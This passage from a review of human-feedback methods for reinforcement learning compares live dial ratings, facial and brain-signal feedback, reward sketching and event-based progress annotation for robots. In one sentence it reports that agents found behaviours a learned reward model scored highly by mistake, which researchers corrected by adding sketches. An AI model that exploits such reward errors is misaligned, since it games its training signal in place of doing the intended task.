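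With the reward models supplying the rewards, the agents trained for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the other games. For the 15 raters with the best test scores, the single-rater version beat GUIDE in all three games. Across all 50 raters, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. The voting version did best in every game, for both the top 15 raters and all 50. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, it also beat a reward that experts had designed from the distance to the target and the area explored. Zhang and colleagues had treated that kind of reward as an upper limit for GUIDE.

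The vote combines more than eight hours of human rating for each of these two games, so it's fair to compare it with an expert's effort but not with a single rater's. An expert might also be able to write a better reward than the hand-designed one that the vote beat. Voting did better than a simple majority, which ignores the margin. Training a single model on everyone's comparisons did better than voting in bowling but not in the two harder games.

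In the treasure hunt, models from the 15 people with the lowest test scores cast 29.8% of the winning votes, almost exactly their 30% share of the group, so they agreed with the majority about as often as the best raters' models did. Yet the best raters trained better agents on their own. The weaker raters' mistakes may be concentrated in a few important moments, such as when the treasure first comes into view, which would barely affect a count of all votes.

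### Why similar moments got different ratings

*Pref-GUIDE* attributes the inconsistent ratings to shifting standards, with people rewarding an agent early on for trying things out and later expecting it to head for the goal. MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with the virtual dog supports the general idea that standards shift, and response lag can't explain its result because people rated each step separately.

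But the ratings in GUIDE came from a live trace, where other causes could produce the same maps:

| Possible cause | What should bring the ratings of similar clips closer together |
|---|---|
| Shifting standards | taking both clips from the same part of the session |
| Leftover response lag | estimating each rater's delay separately |
| Anchoring | matching clips where the mouse started from a similar position |
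| Missing context | matching the ten seconds before each clip as well |

If a rater is 1.5 seconds slower than the program allows for, the ratings would arrive three steps late, and two identical clips would get ratings meant for whatever came just before each of them. With anchoring, raters score the same clip low after a bad stretch and high after a good one. Three images can't show whether the agent has just wandered away from the treasure or is heading there for the first time, though the rater saw which happened. The image network may also treat two clips as alike despite a small but important difference in the agent's position.

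Neither the maps nor the success of the five-second comparisons can separate these causes. The agents did worse when the researchers removed the time limit and compared ratings from the whole session. Drifting standards would produce this result, but ratings given close together also tend to start from similar mouse positions and share the same context.

Comparisons within five seconds can't remove lag or anchoring completely. Suppose the mouse is at −0.8 after a bad stretch, and each rating takes 80% of its value from the previous rating and 20% from the current move. The agent makes a move that deserves 0.8, followed by two that deserve 0. The ratings are −0.48, −0.38 and −0.31. The good move is rated lowest, and the last move's rating is higher by more than the 0.1 margin, so the program records that the person preferred the last move to the good one.

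Existing data would allow a better test. If standards shift, ratings of the same behaviour should change steadily over the ten minutes, with exploration rated lower as the agent improves. If anchoring is the main cause, differences between those ratings should depend on the mouse's position a second or two earlier and hardly at all on how much of the session has passed.

### Reading reactions without a device

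Some researchers do without a rating device and measure the person's reactions directly. Arakawa and colleagues pointed a camera at a trainer's face while a small robot car learned to find its way through a physical maze. A program counted a happy face as +1 and an angry, sad, scared, disgusted or contemptuous one as −1. The car learned even though the program misread about 15% of the expressions.

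*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) uses recordings of electrical activity in the brains of 12 participants. This activity changes briefly when someone notices a mistake, and a pretrained program detects the change and turns it into a reward for a robot. The person doesn't have to choose a number or move a hand, which removes part of the response lag and any influence from a dial's last position. But a signal that marks errors carries less information than a dial, and the program's mistakes in detecting the change replace the rater's mistakes in using a dial.

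The best weight for such a signal depends on how reliable it is. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), agents learned best with a weight of 0.7 on the brain-based feedback and improved only moderately with a weight of 0.4. The best weight would probably be lower for a person whose brain signals are harder to read.

### Drawing the curve while replaying the recording

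Time pressure causes much of the trouble with live ratings. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) removed it by having people rate recordings. In reward sketching, a person moves back and forth through a video of a robot and draws a curve from 0 to 1 that shows how close the robot is to completing its task. The screen shows the frame under the cursor, so the person can find the exact moment when the robot drops a block and lower the curve there. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

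People agreed well on which moments in a recording were better, but they often used different parts of the scale. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model mainly on order. If the sketch puts frame $A$ more than 0.2 above frame $B$ in the same recording, the model pays a penalty unless its own score for $A$ is at least 0.1 higher:

$$\max\{0,\; r(B) - r(A) + 0.1\}$$

The model also uses a marked zone at the top of the drawing area to learn which frames count as success. Like *Pref-GUIDE*, the method keeps the order of the ratings within a period and discards most of the information about their size, but here the period is a whole 20-second recording.

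The researchers collected sketches for 894 recordings of a robot arm lifting a green object, 1,201 of it stacking a green object on a red one, and 585 of it lifting a cloth. The reward model then labelled many hours of other recordings, and an agent learned from all the recordings without using the robot. Each figure in the table shows how often the trained agent succeeded in ten attempts.

| Objects | Lifting | Stacking |
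|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocks | 80% | 60% |
| More varied shapes and positions | 80% | 40% |
| Green objects it had never seen | 50% | 40% |

Eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The agent succeeded in 74% of 50 attempts to lift the cloth. Cabi and colleagues varied the training data and the learning algorithm to see what mattered, but they kept the reward model fixed. Their results therefore show that sketches can be good enough to train a robot, but don't show that sketches are better than buttons or comparisons.

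In early rounds, the agents often found behaviours that the reward model scored highly by mistake. The researchers fixed this by having someone sketch rewards for those recordings and retraining the model, usually two or three times per task. In another experiment, a robot learned to push a USB stick into a computer, starting from 100 sketched demonstrations, while a person added about 65 more sketches. Its success rate, averaged over three repetitions, exceeded 80% within eight hours.

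Cabi and colleagues note that sketching suits tasks in which people can reliably say which of two moments is better. It would be hard to draw a curve for walking, where the same positions repeat, or for a task in which speed matters. Sketching also doesn't remove anchoring, because the person can see the curve so far and may draw the next part to fit it.

### Marking events instead of giving numbers

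Several robotics groups have recently stopped using numerical scores for most of their annotation. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARM* that scoring every frame from 0 to 1 is tiring and that people disagree about what counts as progress. Their annotators instead label stretches of a recording as progressing, regressing or stagnant. A model learns to predict these labels, and a program adds up the predictions into a progress curve.

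Adding up changes lets errors accumulate, as they did when people rated only the change in their mood on a phone. To prevent this, the model also learns to recognise when the task is finished, which fixes the end of the curve at 1. A robot that learned from demonstrations weighted by this curve folded a towel and put it in a box in 99.4% of attempts. That success rate also depends on the 972 recorded episodes and the learning method, so it is only weak evidence of how much the labels helped.

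Other projects differ in how much of the labeling people do. In *HELP* (2026), annotators mark the moments when a robot advances, stalls, slips back or recovers, and give each one a positive or negative progress value. In *FLORA* (2026), annotators list each action with its start, its end and a grade such as normal or failure, and a program copies the grade to every frame of the action. In *Event2Reward* (2026), people mark stalls, setbacks and recoveries, and a program turns these marks into comparisons between moments of the same recording.

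In *HINT* (2026), annotators only mark where each part of the task begins and ends, and a program draws a straight line from 0 to 1 in between. This is quick, but if a robot fumbles for eight seconds and then picks up a screw in the next two, the curve reaches 0.8 before the robot has achieved anything.

*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines boundaries between steps with judgements of quality to avoid this. Suppose a robot has finished six of the nine steps in building a model aeroplane. Halfway through the seventh, its progress is 6.5/9. If it then drops the screw, its progress falls only to 6/9, because it keeps credit for the finished steps. A person with a dial would have to decide how far to turn it for a dropped screw, and might turn it a different distance the next time.

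They also compared ways of annotating directly. Twelve people annotated 100 robot recordings, and two others checked each annotation. The table gives the share of annotations that followed the instructions without needing correction, and the time people took.

| What people provided | Accepted without correction | Minutes per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical progress scores | 76% | 2.6 |
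| Stretches of poor or failed action | 90% | 1.4 |
| Boundaries between parts of the task | 96% | 1.1 |
| Boundaries and poor stretches | 90% | 1.5 |

Following the instructions doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the scoring instructions may just be harder to follow. A second test used Robometer, an existing reward model that, according to *ProcVLM* (2026), learns from progress labels and from comparisons between recordings. When Cao and colleagues trained it on their curves instead of its original progress targets, its score on one measure of consistency rose from 63.9 to 83.8 for the aeroplane and from 76.0 to 87.0 for a model car.

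People can also give each recording a single rating. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants watched short clips of simulated robots and sorted them into as many classes as they liked, but at least two. Because people rate a clip after it ends, response lag can't attach the rating to the wrong moment. But the rating doesn't show which moment was good, so the learning program has to work that out from many clips.

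The study by Cao and colleagues did not include live rating. Rating live with a dial takes one minute per minute of video, so it would be much faster than scoring a recording by hand but would save almost no time over marking boundaries. The main practical advantage of live rating is that the agent can learn while the person is still watching.
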